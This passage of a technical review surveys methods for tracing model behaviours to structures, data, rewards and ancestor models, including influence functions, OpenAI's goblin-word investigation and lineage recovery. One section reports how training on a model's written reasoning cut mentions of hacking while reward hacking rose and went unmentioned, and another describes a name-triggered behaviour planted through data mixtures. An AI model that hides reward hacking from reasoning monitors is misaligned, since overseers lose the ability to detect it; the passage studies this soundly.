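Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) examined why networks develop selective neurons if they can do without them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, they followed a larger network, ResNet-50, through 90 epochs, or passes through its training images. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last layers. Disabling selective neurons in the early and middle layers did more damage at the start of training than later, although disabling random neurons did even more damage.

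Ranadive and colleagues then applied a strong penalty to those layers, starting at different epochs. Accuracy fell if the penalty began at epoch 0, but hardly changed if it began anywhere from epoch 1 to epoch 5. They conclude that the selective neurons in a trained network are vestigial and that these neurons only helped the network begin learning.

The evidence that selective neurons are unnecessary later in training is stronger than the evidence that they are essential at the start. A penalty one-twentieth as strong did no harm even when applied from epoch 0, which fits the earlier results. The strong penalty may have hindered early learning simply because it was so large. At an average selectivity of 0.3, it adds 6 to the loss, almost as much as the classification loss of an untrained network guessing among 1,000 classes (about 6.9). Networks that received the strong penalty for only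 the first four epochs also recovered by about epoch 20, so early selectivity affected how fast they learned more than what they could eventually learn.

### In-context learning that fades

An ability can also disappear while the training loss continues to fall. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to label handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled characters followed by an unlabelled one, and three of the eight belonged to the same class as the unlabelled character. The model could find these matching examples and copy their label, which is in-context learning. But each class always had the same label, so the model could also memorise the labels in its weights.

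Two tests separated these strategies. In one, the researchers assigned new labels at random within each input, so the model had to rely on the examples. In the other, they left out all examples of the class in question, so only memorised labels could help. In-context learning appeared first, peaked, then faded as memorisation slowly improved. Singh and colleagues trained most of their models for 50 million steps. An earlier study of the same task had stopped after 500,000, before the peak, so its results showed no decline.

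In-context learning faded at every model depth tested, and also when the images were replaced with data derived from a language model's tokens. More classes slowed the fading, as did a moderately uneven distribution, in which a few classes are common and most are rare. An extremely uneven distribution prevented in-context learning from appearing at all.

Their explanation is that in-context learning and memorisation compete for space inside the network, and they tested it in two ways. First, they trained wider networks, which have more space, and in-context learning faded less. When the training data allowed only one strategy, extra width consistently helped memorisation but not in-context learning, which suggests that the wider networks were not simply better at in-context learning. Second, they penalised large weights. A moderate penalty on the whole network stopped the fading for as long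 as they trained. Penalising only the feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located memorised information, or only the layers that process the images, reduced the fading, but penalising only the attention layers did not.

These results support the idea of competition but don't explain why memorisation wins when both strategies solve the task. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention never picks out the matching examples perfectly, which gives memorisation a small advantage.

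They lacked the computing resources to repeat the experiment on large language models. Ordinary language has many different words, distributed very unevenly, and both properties delay the fading. In the models of Olsson and colleagues, the in-context learning score stayed level after its initial rise. However, Biderman and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Yin and Steinhardt found that large language models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise it.

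### Attention patterns across hundreds of models

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of whether a structure and a behaviour go together across training runs, reported in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers on the bracket task that Wang and Murfet also used, in which the training data fit both a counting rule and a nesting rule. The models had one to three layers and different settings, with 15 combinations of starting weights and data order for each setting. All the models learned the training task almost perfectly, but they disagreed on new rows for which the two rules give different answers.

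A row breaks the nesting rule if, at any position, the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. In some models, an attention head gave the positions where this happens consistently more attention than other positions, or consistently less. The researchers looked for these heads using only rows like those in training, then predicted that a model with at least one such head would apply the nesting rule to new rows.

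Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head judged most of the new rows by nesting. Of all the models that judged most new rows this way, 68% had such a head. The association held for two-layer and three-layer models separately, so depth alone does not explain it. In a second experiment, 79 models learned to turn statements into questions. Of those with a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary, 76% mostly followed the grammatical rule on new sentences.

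Li and colleagues then removed the attention patterns by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with heads that always attended to violations became worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected if those heads helped implement it. Much more common were heads that attended to violations only when the last position in the row was itself a violation, and models with these heads became better at applying the rule once the pattern was removed. The presence of these heads therefore predicted that a model would apply the rule, even though their attention pattern interfered with it. They may have been a side effect of learning the rule. Strengthening them on the assumption that they caused the behaviour would probably have weakened it. In the question task, the same kind of intervention had almost no effect.

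Correlation across seeds can therefore mislead about causes. For BERT there was no correlation, although the training experiments found an effect, and here the correlation was strong but the effect had the opposite sign. Correlation is still useful for predicting how a model will handle unfamiliar inputs, since a reliable predictor does not have to be the cause.

The bracket models also show that vestigial structure can matter. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without a penalty on large weights, 18 judged the new rows only by whether the first bracket was an opening one. They could not have been using this shortcut on familiar rows, because it fails on half of the incorrect ones. Other one-layer models seemed to use the same shortcut for part of training and then drop it. Li and colleagues suggest that the 18 models had learned to override it on familiar rows only. A comparison with earlier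 checkpoints would have revealed this leftover shortcut, which tests on familiar data would have missed.

### What can go wrong

A training penalty usually changes more than its target. Grammatically related words are often next to each other, so penalising BERT's attention between them also discouraged attention to nearby words in general. The suppressed models paid less attention to neighbouring words, which might account for some of their trouble with grammar. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the true cause could be something closely tied to syntactic attention. A useful control would apply an equally strong penalty to attention between unrelated words at the same distances.

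Biologists have had the same problem with much more precise tools. Li and colleagues mention that, in one case, cutting DNA with the gene-editing method CRISPR activated a gene that suppresses tumours. Experimenters unintentionally selected cells in which that gene's response was defective, which confounded research on cancer genetics.

The timing of an intervention can also harm the model. Removing the penalty during BERT's early improvement produced the worst models, so a researcher who intervenes while a behaviour is forming may mistake the effects of the disruption for evidence about the cause. Applying and removing an irrelevant penalty at the same steps would help show which effects come from the disruption alone.

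Suppressing a structure can also make it look irrelevant when it does produce the behaviour in ordinary training, because the network may find another way to do the same thing. The experiment therefore shows whether a network can learn the behaviour without the structure, not whether networks normally do. Researchers can search the new model for a replacement mechanism, as Leavitt and Morcos did for combinations of neurons, but the search covers only the alternatives they thought of.

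Cost limits all of these designs. Li and colleagues trained their bracket models in about 25 hours on one modern processor, but even the largest had only about 150,000 weights. The main BERT comparison needed 12 runs, with three seeds for each of four conditions. Ettinger and colleagues estimated a cost of $2.75 million for Olmo 3 32B Think, so 12 runs at that price would cost $33 million. Forking from a late checkpoint uses much less computing power, since ten branches that each repeat the last tenth of training use about as much as one full run. But a fork taken after a structure has formed cannot show how the model would have developed if the structure had never formed.

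## Tracing a behaviour to particular data or rewards

Suppressing a structure during training can show whether a behaviour depends on it, but not which text or reward led the network to develop it. Researchers look for the text with training data attribution, which estimates how a behaviour would have changed without a particular training example. The direct method is to retrain the model without that example. This is practical for one suspected document in a small model, but not for searching a whole corpus. A standard Pythia model trained on about 146 million passages, so checking each one would take about 146 million training runs.

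### Influence functions

The usual shortcut is the influence function, which statisticians introduced in the 1970s to find the observations that most affect a fitted line. Every training example normally counts once in the total loss. If example z counted slightly more, the lowest point of the total loss would lie at slightly different weights, and the model's behaviour would change slightly too. The influence function gives the rate of that change:

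influence of z = −(slope of the behaviour) × (curvature of the total loss)⁻¹ × (slope of the loss on z)

In symbols, with φ for the measure of behaviour, ℓ for the loss on z and θ* for the final weights,

I(z, φ) = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*)

The last factor is the direction that raises the loss on z, so extra emphasis on z moves the weights the opposite way. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the loss over all the data curves in each direction. The weights move less where it curves more, so dividing by H gives the distance they would move. The first factor converts that movement into a change in behaviour, which can be any quantity that is differentiable with respect to the weights, such as the log-probability of a refusal phrase. Removing z means counting it zero times instead of once, so the predicted effect of removal is −I.

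Suppose a model has one weight, w, and predicts the number w whatever the input. Its training data are 2, 3, 4 and 11, and its loss on each number y is ½(w − y)². The total loss is lowest at the mean, so w is 5. To find out how much the 11 raised the prediction, take w itself as the behaviour, which has a slope of 1. Each example adds 1 to the curvature, so H is 4, and the slope of the loss on the 11 is 5 − 11, or −6. Then

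I = −1 × ¼ × (−6) = 1.5

The formula predicts that without the 11 the model would output 3.5. The mean of the other three numbers is 3, so the real drop is 2 rather than the predicted 1.5. The formula is off because it extrapolates from a tiny change in the emphasis on the 11 to its complete removal. The error shrinks as the dataset grows. With 1,000 examples averaging 5, the predicted drop from removing an 11 is 0.006 and the real one is 0.006006.

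The formula is harder to apply to large networks. A Hessian for a billion weights has a billion times a billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. In a degenerate landscape, some directions have no curvature, and the formula would divide by zero. Researchers usually avoid this by adding a small constant to the curvature, but the result then depends partly on the constant. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, which is rarely true of an intermediate checkpoint.

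*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* therefore uses a Bayesian version, which relies on the same kind of sampling around a checkpoint as susceptibilities do:

I(z, φ) = −Cov(loss on z, φ)

In the example with four numbers, the sampled values of w have a mean of 5 and a variance of ¼. The covariance is −1.5, which gives the same influence as before. This version needs no Hessian and works at any checkpoint, although uncertainty in the sampling carries over to the result.

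### The average effect and the effect in one run

Biderman and colleagues point out that work on attribution often confuses two questions. The first is how a training example affects models on average, across repeated runs with the data reshuffled. The second is how the example affected one existing model, given the run that produced it. The answers differ because data from late in training have a larger effect on the finished model.

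A training example's effect in one run can differ greatly from its average effect over all possible orders of the data. Suppose a simple learner takes 100 steps, each time moving a tenth of the way from its current value towards the next example. The last example then determines 10% of the final value, and the one 20 steps earlier only about 1.2%. Averaged over all possible orders, each example determines 1%, so the one that came last had ten times its average effect.

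A developer choosing data for the next model needs to know an example's average effect across training runs, because the random details of the previous run will not recur. Estimating this average takes many retrainings, since the effect of one example is usually smaller than the differences between seeds. Explaining why an existing model behaves as it does requires the example's effect in the actual run. This can be measured by repeating the run with the same starting weights and data order, but without the example. The comparison is only valid if the same procedure reproduces the original run when the example is included, and attempts to repeat DataDecide runs on other hardware failed to reproduce them. Starting from a checkpoint saved shortly before the example leaves less training to reproduce.

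Classical influence functions do not settle the matter for either question, since nothing in the formula depends on the order of the data.

### How influence changes during training

An example can help a model at one point in training and harm it at another. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* derives this from the theory of transitions between solutions. Suppose that during a transition a share p of the sampled weights belongs to the old solution and the rest to the new one. The covariance between the losses on examples i and j is then

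Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = average covariance within each solution + p(1 − p) dᵢdⱼ

where d is the difference between the two solutions in the average loss on each example. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 halfway through the transition but only about 0.01 when one solution has 99% of the probability. The extra term therefore produces a peak in mid-transition, and the peak is largest for the examples on which the solutions disagree most. If the new solution is better on both examples, emphasising one helps the other. If it is better on one and worse on the other, emphasising one does harm. Influence can also change sign because the covariance within the new solution differs from that within the old.

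The researchers first tested this on a small linear network that receives the name of an object and predicts its features. The network learns to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. While it was learning the first distinction, extra emphasis on the dog improved its predictions for the sparrow. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, extra emphasis on the dog made those predictions worse, and the harm peaked as that distinction formed. Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern over time. Removing examples for only a short period did the most damage when their estimated influence was highest. These experiments provide good causal evidence, in a network simple enough that the researchers could also derive the result mathematically.

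The researchers measured influence between types of token in the Pythia models. Opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, helped each other very early in training but soon began to harm each other, as the models learned to tell them apart. Among tokens that continue a repeated pattern, mutual influence grew from around step 128 until about step 30,000, then fell. The researchers connect this pattern to induction heads, but those heads form well after step 128, so the early growth may reflect a cruder response to repetition.

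Unlike these measurements, an experiment on a small language model involved retraining. Giving repeated patterns extra emphasis sped up the formation of induction heads significantly more when the heads were just beginning to form than it did earlier. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* had found that influential examples from other periods could replace those the model received at the transition. The two results are compatible, since the model was most responsive to a kind of text at a certain time, but no particular passage was necessary.

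Stagewise attribution traces a behaviour to particular data and to the period of training when those data had their effect. Other methods, such as TracIn, add up an example's contributions over many checkpoints. If an example lowers the loss on a test question by 3 units early in training and raises it by 3 units later, its total is zero. That total may be right for the finished model, but it hides the example's earlier effect, and later stages may have built on what the model learned then.

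### Creature words in ChatGPT

In reinforcement learning the model writes the text it learns from, so the useful comparison is usually with a model trained on a different reward rather than one trained without a particular document. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation of this kind in a commercial model. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and the company checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be counted too. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. Comparing successive models can show when the rise happened but cannot explain it, because the models differ in many ways at once.

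The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI divided the responses by the personality the user had chosen. The Nerdy personality, which came with standing instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension, produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. This correlation has at least two possible explanations. The instructions might draw out creature metaphors by themselves, or training for the personality might have encouraged them. The correlation is also evidence against the idea that the model had picked up a general internet fashion, which should have spread more evenly across personalities.

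OpenAI then used its coding agent Codex to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward intended to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Differences between tasks cannot explain this result, but it is still a correlation. An answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward may have responded to those. Replacing "goblin" with a duller noun in the same answers and scoring them again would show whether the word itself raised the score. OpenAI does not report such a test or the size of the score difference.

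Even a small difference can matter. Many reinforcement learning methods penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, with a strength usually written β. If answers containing a word earn δ more reward than otherwise similar answers, the best policy under that penalty multiplies the odds of the word by

e^(δ/β)

A 175% increase in a rare word's frequency would need a δ only about as large as β. The formula also implies that a word with zero probability stays at zero. A reward can amplify a habit of mentioning goblins, but the model must first mention them for some other reason.

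The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet creature words also spread to responses without them. OpenAI tracked both kinds of sample over training and found that mentions of these words rose by nearly the same proportion in each. Mentions could still be concentrated in the Nerdy personality. For example, if they go from 78 to 156 per million responses under Nerdy and from 1 to 2 elsewhere, both rates have doubled. We would also expect equal proportional rises if training had raised the words' scores by a similar amount in every context. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. That is plausible, but another reward that favoured creature words everywhere could produce the same parallel rise. A much stronger test would compare two branches trained from one checkpoint, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, but OpenAI's account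 doesn't include such a comparison.

The company also proposes a feedback loop in which a reward makes a verbal tic more frequent, the model's outputs are then used for supervised fine-tuning, and the next round of training makes the tic more frequent again. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The search shows that the material for such a loop existed, but not how much of the habit the loop caused. A word search could find these examples because the tic is visible in the text, but models can also pick up some traits from data that never mention them.

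OpenAI then intervened in three ways. It retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words then became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. This shows that the personality had been eliciting many of the mentions in use, but the model's weights had not changed, so the drop is little evidence about the effects of training. OpenAI also changed the training itself by removing the reward and filtering creature words out of the data. It reports no separate result for either change, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

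GPT-5.5 is harder to explain. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy responses excluded. Its training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the fine-tuning data may have carried the habit over, but the published evidence does not show how much the data contributed. OpenAI later added an instruction against goblins to the standing prompt in Codex, which suppresses the habit but does not remove it from the model.

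The origin of the habit is also unclear. The company says it may have started before GPT-5.1 and links to a Reddit thread, and some users had apparently noticed goblins by April 2025. If the habit did start earlier, the Nerdy reward amplified an existing tendency. The company also does not explain why a reward for playful language favoured goblins over other playful words.

People outside the company could study only the behaviour. *goblin mode 24 hours later* cites traffic from the comparison site LM Arena as evidence of the habit, but also describes about an hour of failed attempts to elicit it in simple chats. When asked for a creature beginning with G, with no standing prompt, GPT-5.1 answered "goblin" in none of ten tries and GPT-5.2 in five. A word's frequency can almost triple and still be too low for the word to appear in a short test.

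The reward comparison was the most informative part of the investigation, and it came months after the first count. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) proposes Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to replace the mostly qualitative arguments about such changes with quantities that researchers can compare and test.

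### Training pressure on written reasoning

Developers can sometimes estimate the effect of a training pressure from runs they already have. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) does this for training that acts directly on a model's written reasoning. Many models reason in writing before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

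Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

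If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who relied on the reasoning would have seen slightly fewer hacks when the model was hacking more.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The goblin investigation lacked this kind of comparison, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. It does not establish that the pressure also caused the increase in hacking, because reinforcement learning can produce that by itself. The evidence also comes from only one small run and one similar run, with no repeats under different seeds. Even so, it gives developers a reason not to train directly on what their models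 write in their reasoning.

### Effects that do not add up

Attribution methods usually give each example a score, but adding up the scores can give the wrong effect for a whole dataset. For example, if a corpus contains the same fact twice, removing either copy alone may change nothing. Both copies then score zero, even though removing them together erases the fact and has a large effect.

Conversely, data that has little effect alone can have a large effect when combined with other, harmless data, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for the name of a bird, answered with names from an 1838 book that have since gone out of use. Every request began with the name Michael. Earlier work had shown that such answers can give a model a general 19th-century manner, but here only 8.1%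 of answers to unrelated questions that mentioned Michael had that manner. When Clarke and colleagues added 20,000 similar requests that began with other names and were answered with bird names still in use, the rate rose to 71.9%. The rate stayed low for questions that mentioned other people.

Their explanation is that every old-fashioned answer in the first dataset coincides with both a question about birds and the name Michael. Training links the old-fashioned style mainly to the bird questions, which make up most of each prompt, so the style does not appear on other subjects. The modern bird names show that a bird question alone does not call for the style, which leaves the name Michael as the cue. In a simple regression model, the added data strengthen the link with the name only if they resemble the original task, and general instruction data indeed had no such effect in the bird experiment.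 Clarke and colleagues treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis, partly because it cannot explain why enough of the original data sometimes works alone.

Dividing the credit between the two datasets makes little sense here, because most of the behaviour depends on having both. Removing the modern names from the mixture lowers the rate of the behaviour by about 64 percentage points. Removing the old names should lower it by about 67, judging by a related experiment in which models trained only on modern names showed the behaviour at most 4.9% of the time. The two effects add up to about 131 points, but the whole rate is only 71.9%.

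Extra training does not seem to explain the result. When the researchers trained another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, with 100 old names instead of 600, but for the same number of steps and on the same total number of examples, the rate was 7.7%, compared with 77.3%. They also found a similar interaction in a small classifier of handwritten digits, so it is not limited to language models. But the language experiments used two small models and did not include pretraining, and the program that judged the 19th-century manner was lenient.

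Influence functions are a poor guide to interactions of this size. They measure the effect of giving some data slightly more or less weight while the rest of the training set stays fixed, so a score computed for one mixture may not hold for another. Screening a dataset by itself has the same weakness, because the dataset's effect may depend on data that a developer adds later. The only reliable check is to train with and without whole groups of data, separately and together, but a corpus with 100 components has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three to test.

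## Establishing which model descends from which

A model can also inherit a behaviour from an older model whose weights it started from, in which case the data or reward responsible was part of the older model's training. Before claiming this, researchers have to establish the ancestry, because unrelated models can behave alike. Comparing a model with the wrong parent also misrepresents what the model's own training changed. Developers often leave the parent out of the documentation, and a few hide it. Some models have several parents because their makers merged the weights of existing models.

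### Documented ancestry

Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, lets uploaders name a model's parent in an optional tag, which nobody verifies. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) surveyed about 800,000 models there. About 60% had either no model card (the page that documents a model) or a card that said nothing useful about the model's origin. Other cards often named only the original base model. Based on a reading of 500 cards, the paper estimated that at most a fifth of all the models had a documented parent.

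Parent models can also disappear from the site. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that 1,612 of 33,870 models named as parents were no longer there. One of them, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, accounted for 3,038 broken references.

The largest study of documented ancestry is *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* by Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), which covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They built family trees by linking parent to child wherever a tag marked one model as a fine-tuned version of another. To compare relatives, they left out merged models, so that no model had more than one parent, then sampled pairs and compared their metadata, such as licence, task and supported languages. Their main measure was the cosine similarity between the two records' term counts, with rare terms given more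 weight. Other measures, and a comparison of the model cards, gave broadly similar results.

Related models were more alike than random pairs, but siblings were more alike than parent and child. If changes were random, siblings would be less alike than parent and child, because siblings are separated by two sets of changes instead of one. The children must therefore tend to change in the same direction. For example, a child's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivative models' cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated".

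The study compared descriptions of models, not their behaviour. Siblings' descriptions all include the tag that names their parent, and they may also look alike because the same fine-tuning software filled them in. Finding out whether siblings refuse the same requests would require running the models. The trees also include only the relationships that uploaders chose to log.

### Rebuilding a tree from weights

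When documentation is missing, a model's weights are good evidence of which family it belongs to, because fine-tuning moves them only a short distance. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (Falk, Meynent and colleagues, 2025) trained 10 image classifiers from scratch and fine-tuned each in 24 ways. The fine-tuned models in the main analysis were on average 325 units from their own ancestor, while the 10 ancestors were about 2,750 units from one another.

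Finding the parent within a family is harder. The 2024 method of Horwitz and colleagues, called MoTHer, works as follows.

1. Measure the distance between the weights of every pair of models, and sort the models into families.
2. Within each family, prefer links between models that are close together.
3. Use a second measurement to decide which end of each link is the parent.
4. Find the tree with the lowest total cost, where a link costs its length plus a penalty if it runs against the preferred direction.

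Suppose a family has four models with these distances:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6.7 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 0 | 7.2 |
| D | 6.7 | 6 | 7.2 | 0 |

The shortest link is A–B, followed by B–C. A–C is next, but A and C are already connected through B, so the last link is B–D. This gives a tree with B in the middle, but it doesn't show which model came first, because the distance from A to B is the same as from B to A. The table is consistent with any of the four models being the original. For example, A could be the ancestor, with B as its child and C and D as its grandchildren, or B could be the parent of the other three.

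For direction, MoTHer uses kurtosis, which is high when a few weights lie very far from the average:

E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

Here w is a weight, μ is the average weight in its layer, and E means the average over the layer. In the models the team examined, kurtosis rose during general pretraining and fell during fine-tuning. If A has a kurtosis of 5.2, B 5.0, C 4.7 and D 4.8, and fine-tuning produced all the descendants, then A is the ancestor because its kurtosis is highest. For successive stages of pretraining, the ancestor is the model with the lowest kurtosis, so the user has to know which kind of training took place.

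If B were deleted from the example, the shortest remaining links would join C and D directly to A. A behaviour they both inherited from B would then look like one they had acquired separately. Very similar siblings cause a different error. If C and D were only 3 apart, perhaps because they were trained on the same data with slightly different settings, the method would wrongly identify one as the parent of the other.

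MoTHer identified 94% to 100% of parents among image models that its developers had fine-tuned themselves when a group used one type of fine-tuning, and fewer when a group mixed two types. On three real families from Hugging Face, it identified only 19% to 51%, according to the 2025 study by Horwitz and colleagues. Their newer method reached 79% to 85% on the same families by adding facts about how people use the site. For example, the parent was uploaded before the child in 99.73% of documented pairs. Compressed copies of a model almost never have children, and without a rule for them, accuracy on the Llama family fell from 80% to 37%. The correct answers for the Hugging Face tests came from uploaders' own records, so undetected errors in those records would lower a correct method's score.

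Falk and colleagues tested MoTHer on sets of 10 ancestors with 12 descendants each. The table shows how the results depended on what differed between the descendants. The F1 score combines the share of predicted links that are correct with the share of real links found.

| Difference between descendants | F1 score | Accuracy over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Length of fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.997 |
| Seed | 0.09 | 0.987 |
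| Learning rate (step size) | 0.08 | 0.987 |
| Final classification layer | 0.08 | 0.987 |
| Optimiser | 0.00 | 0.986 |

An F1 score of 0.09 here means about 11 of the 120 links were right. Accuracy stays high because nearly all pairs of models are unlinked, and a method that predicted no links would score 0.993. The result for seeds conflicts with a small test in which Horwitz and colleagues correctly placed three siblings with different seeds, so the method does not always fail on such siblings. But a high score on one collection does not guarantee a high score on another.

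### Checking a suspected parent

Often the question concerns only one suspected parent. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, test whether the change in what the child knows fits the change in its weights. They build a third network to represent the change:

θ_change = θ_start + θ_parent − θ_child

Here θ_start stands for the weights from which the parent's own training began. For language models, all three networks answer the same 300 questions, and their answers are converted into lists of numbers. A small trained network then combines the child's list with the third network's. If the child descends from the parent, the combined list should resemble the parent's, since the parent's knowledge is either still in the child or part of the change.

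With models based on Llama-3.1-8B, the test recognised 97% of true descendants and wrongly accepted 2% of unrelated models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figures were 99% and 1%. At a 2% false-positive rate, checking a model against 500 unrelated candidates would produce about ten false parents. In one group of image classifiers, similarity scores fell with each generation. They were typically 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents, so the test can often tell a parent from a more distant ancestor.

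Shang and colleagues' test for descent requires the weights of both models, the parent's starting weights, and known pairs of relatives to train on. The starting weights of Llama-3.1-8B are not public, so they used the published base model as the starting point and its fine-tuned versions as the parents. They also prove that only true descendants can pass the test, but the proof assumes that the weight difference between unrelated models lacks the structure that fine-tuning creates, so the measured error rates are better evidence.

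### Inferring the path of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a task makes its training examples more probable, and later descendants keep some of that increase. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) use this in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* to rebuild whole trees without access to the weights. They need only the log-probabilities that each model gives to chosen texts. For every ordered pair of models and every task, they calculate the average change in log-probability from the first model to the second. The score for the first being the parent of the second is

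largest change − max(second-largest change, |lowest change|)

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on mathematics to make model M, then fine-tunes M on translation to make model T.

| Proposed parent → child | Change on mathematics | Change on translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| M → T | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Base → T | +0.4 | +0.5 | 0.1 |
| T → M | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The true parent scores highest because only one task separates it from the child. Unlike a distance, the score changes when the two models swap places, so it also shows which model descends from the other. A program then finds the tree with the highest total score.

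Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 trees of seven or nine language models. It correctly identified 74% of parents when they used the examples the models were fine-tuned on, and 56% when they used other examples from the same datasets. Building the trees from how often the models' outputs agreed, with the root supplied, identified 62% of parents with the fine-tuning examples and 51% with the other examples. Guessing would identify about 17% in a seven-model tree. A simpler variant of the method identified 84% with the fine-tuning examples but only 50% with the other examples.

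These figures assume that the investigator knows the original model and every task used in the family, that no intermediate model is missing, and that nobody merged any models. All models in a tree also had the same training settings. Under these favourable conditions, distances between weights recovered every link in all 25 trees, though they did not show which model in each linked pair was the parent. Path inference is therefore mainly useful when the weights are closed.

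### Comparing outputs when weights are closed

Users of many commercial models can see only their outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test of descent that needs nothing else. It gives the suspected parent and child the same random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation, and counts how often both produce the same next token. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so no fixed level of agreement proves descent, and the test also compares the child with a set of unrelated control models. The result is positive only if the child agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with every control. For example, if the child agrees with the suspected parent on 420 of 1,000 prompts and with no control on more than 310, chance is an unlikely explanation.

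The test found 80% to 90% of the true relationships in two collections totalling over 600 models, and 90% to 95% of its positive results were correct. The largest models had 4 billion weights. Heavy fine-tuning can erase the resemblance between related models, and a developer who knows about the test might hide the resemblance deliberately.

Models trained on similar data can give similar answers without sharing any weights, which is the more serious problem for a historical explanation. Training one model on another's outputs may have the same effect. The choice of controls is therefore important. The strictest controls would be models from other runs of the suspected parent's training recipe, because they share its data but not its weights. Such models are rarely public.

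Agreement between outputs is also symmetric, so it cannot show which model came first. *PhyloLM* (2024) borrows a method from genetics, treating each prompt as a gene and the possible next tokens as its variants, and draws a family tree from the similarities. The tree groups known families correctly, but it has no root and places every model at the tip of a branch, even ancestors of other models. *Stemma* (2026) uses the source model's token scores to design its test prompts and needs only text from the suspect model. It tests whether two models are related and does not aim to rebuild a tree.

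### Merged models

A merged model has more than one parent, so a correct record of descent must be a network in which lines can join as well as split. The usual merging methods compute each weight as roughly a weighted average of the corresponding weights in the parents. The 2025 method of Horwitz and colleagues allows for multiple parents, but mostly relies on merging software having recorded them.

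*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) recovers a merged model's parents and their shares from the weights. It reads the same sample of weight positions from every model and subtracts the base model's weights before comparing them. Comparing the weights directly works badly because parents fine-tuned from one base have almost identical weights. For example, two weights might be (10, 10) in the base, (12, 10) in one parent, (10, 14) in the other and (11, 11) in the merged model. The parents then differ from the base by (2, 0) and (0, 4), and the merged model differs by (1, 1), so it contains half of the first parent's change and a quarter of the second's.

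For one real merge with a published recipe, the estimated shares of each parent were within 0.011 of the true ones. In a separate test on ordinary descendants, the tool identified the right base model in all 13 cases and made no false match among 107 unrelated pairs. With only 13 cases, though, a tool that was right 80% of the time would still get a perfect score about once in 18 attempts. The tool can identify only parents in its database, and fine-tuning after a merge makes the evidence much weaker. On a scale where an exact merge scores near 1, a merge that was later fine-tuned scores about 0.4, and an ordinary sibling of one candidate parent scores about 0.25. Bin Adil and Aamir set the threshold at 0.30 because they consider wrongly reporting a merge worse than missing one.

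A merged model may inherit a parent's behaviour out of proportion to the share of weights it takes from that parent. A model that takes 30% of its weights from one parent may have all of that parent's refusals or none of them, so claiming that a merged model inherited a behaviour requires testing every parent for it.

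## Separating what the base model contributes from what post-training adds

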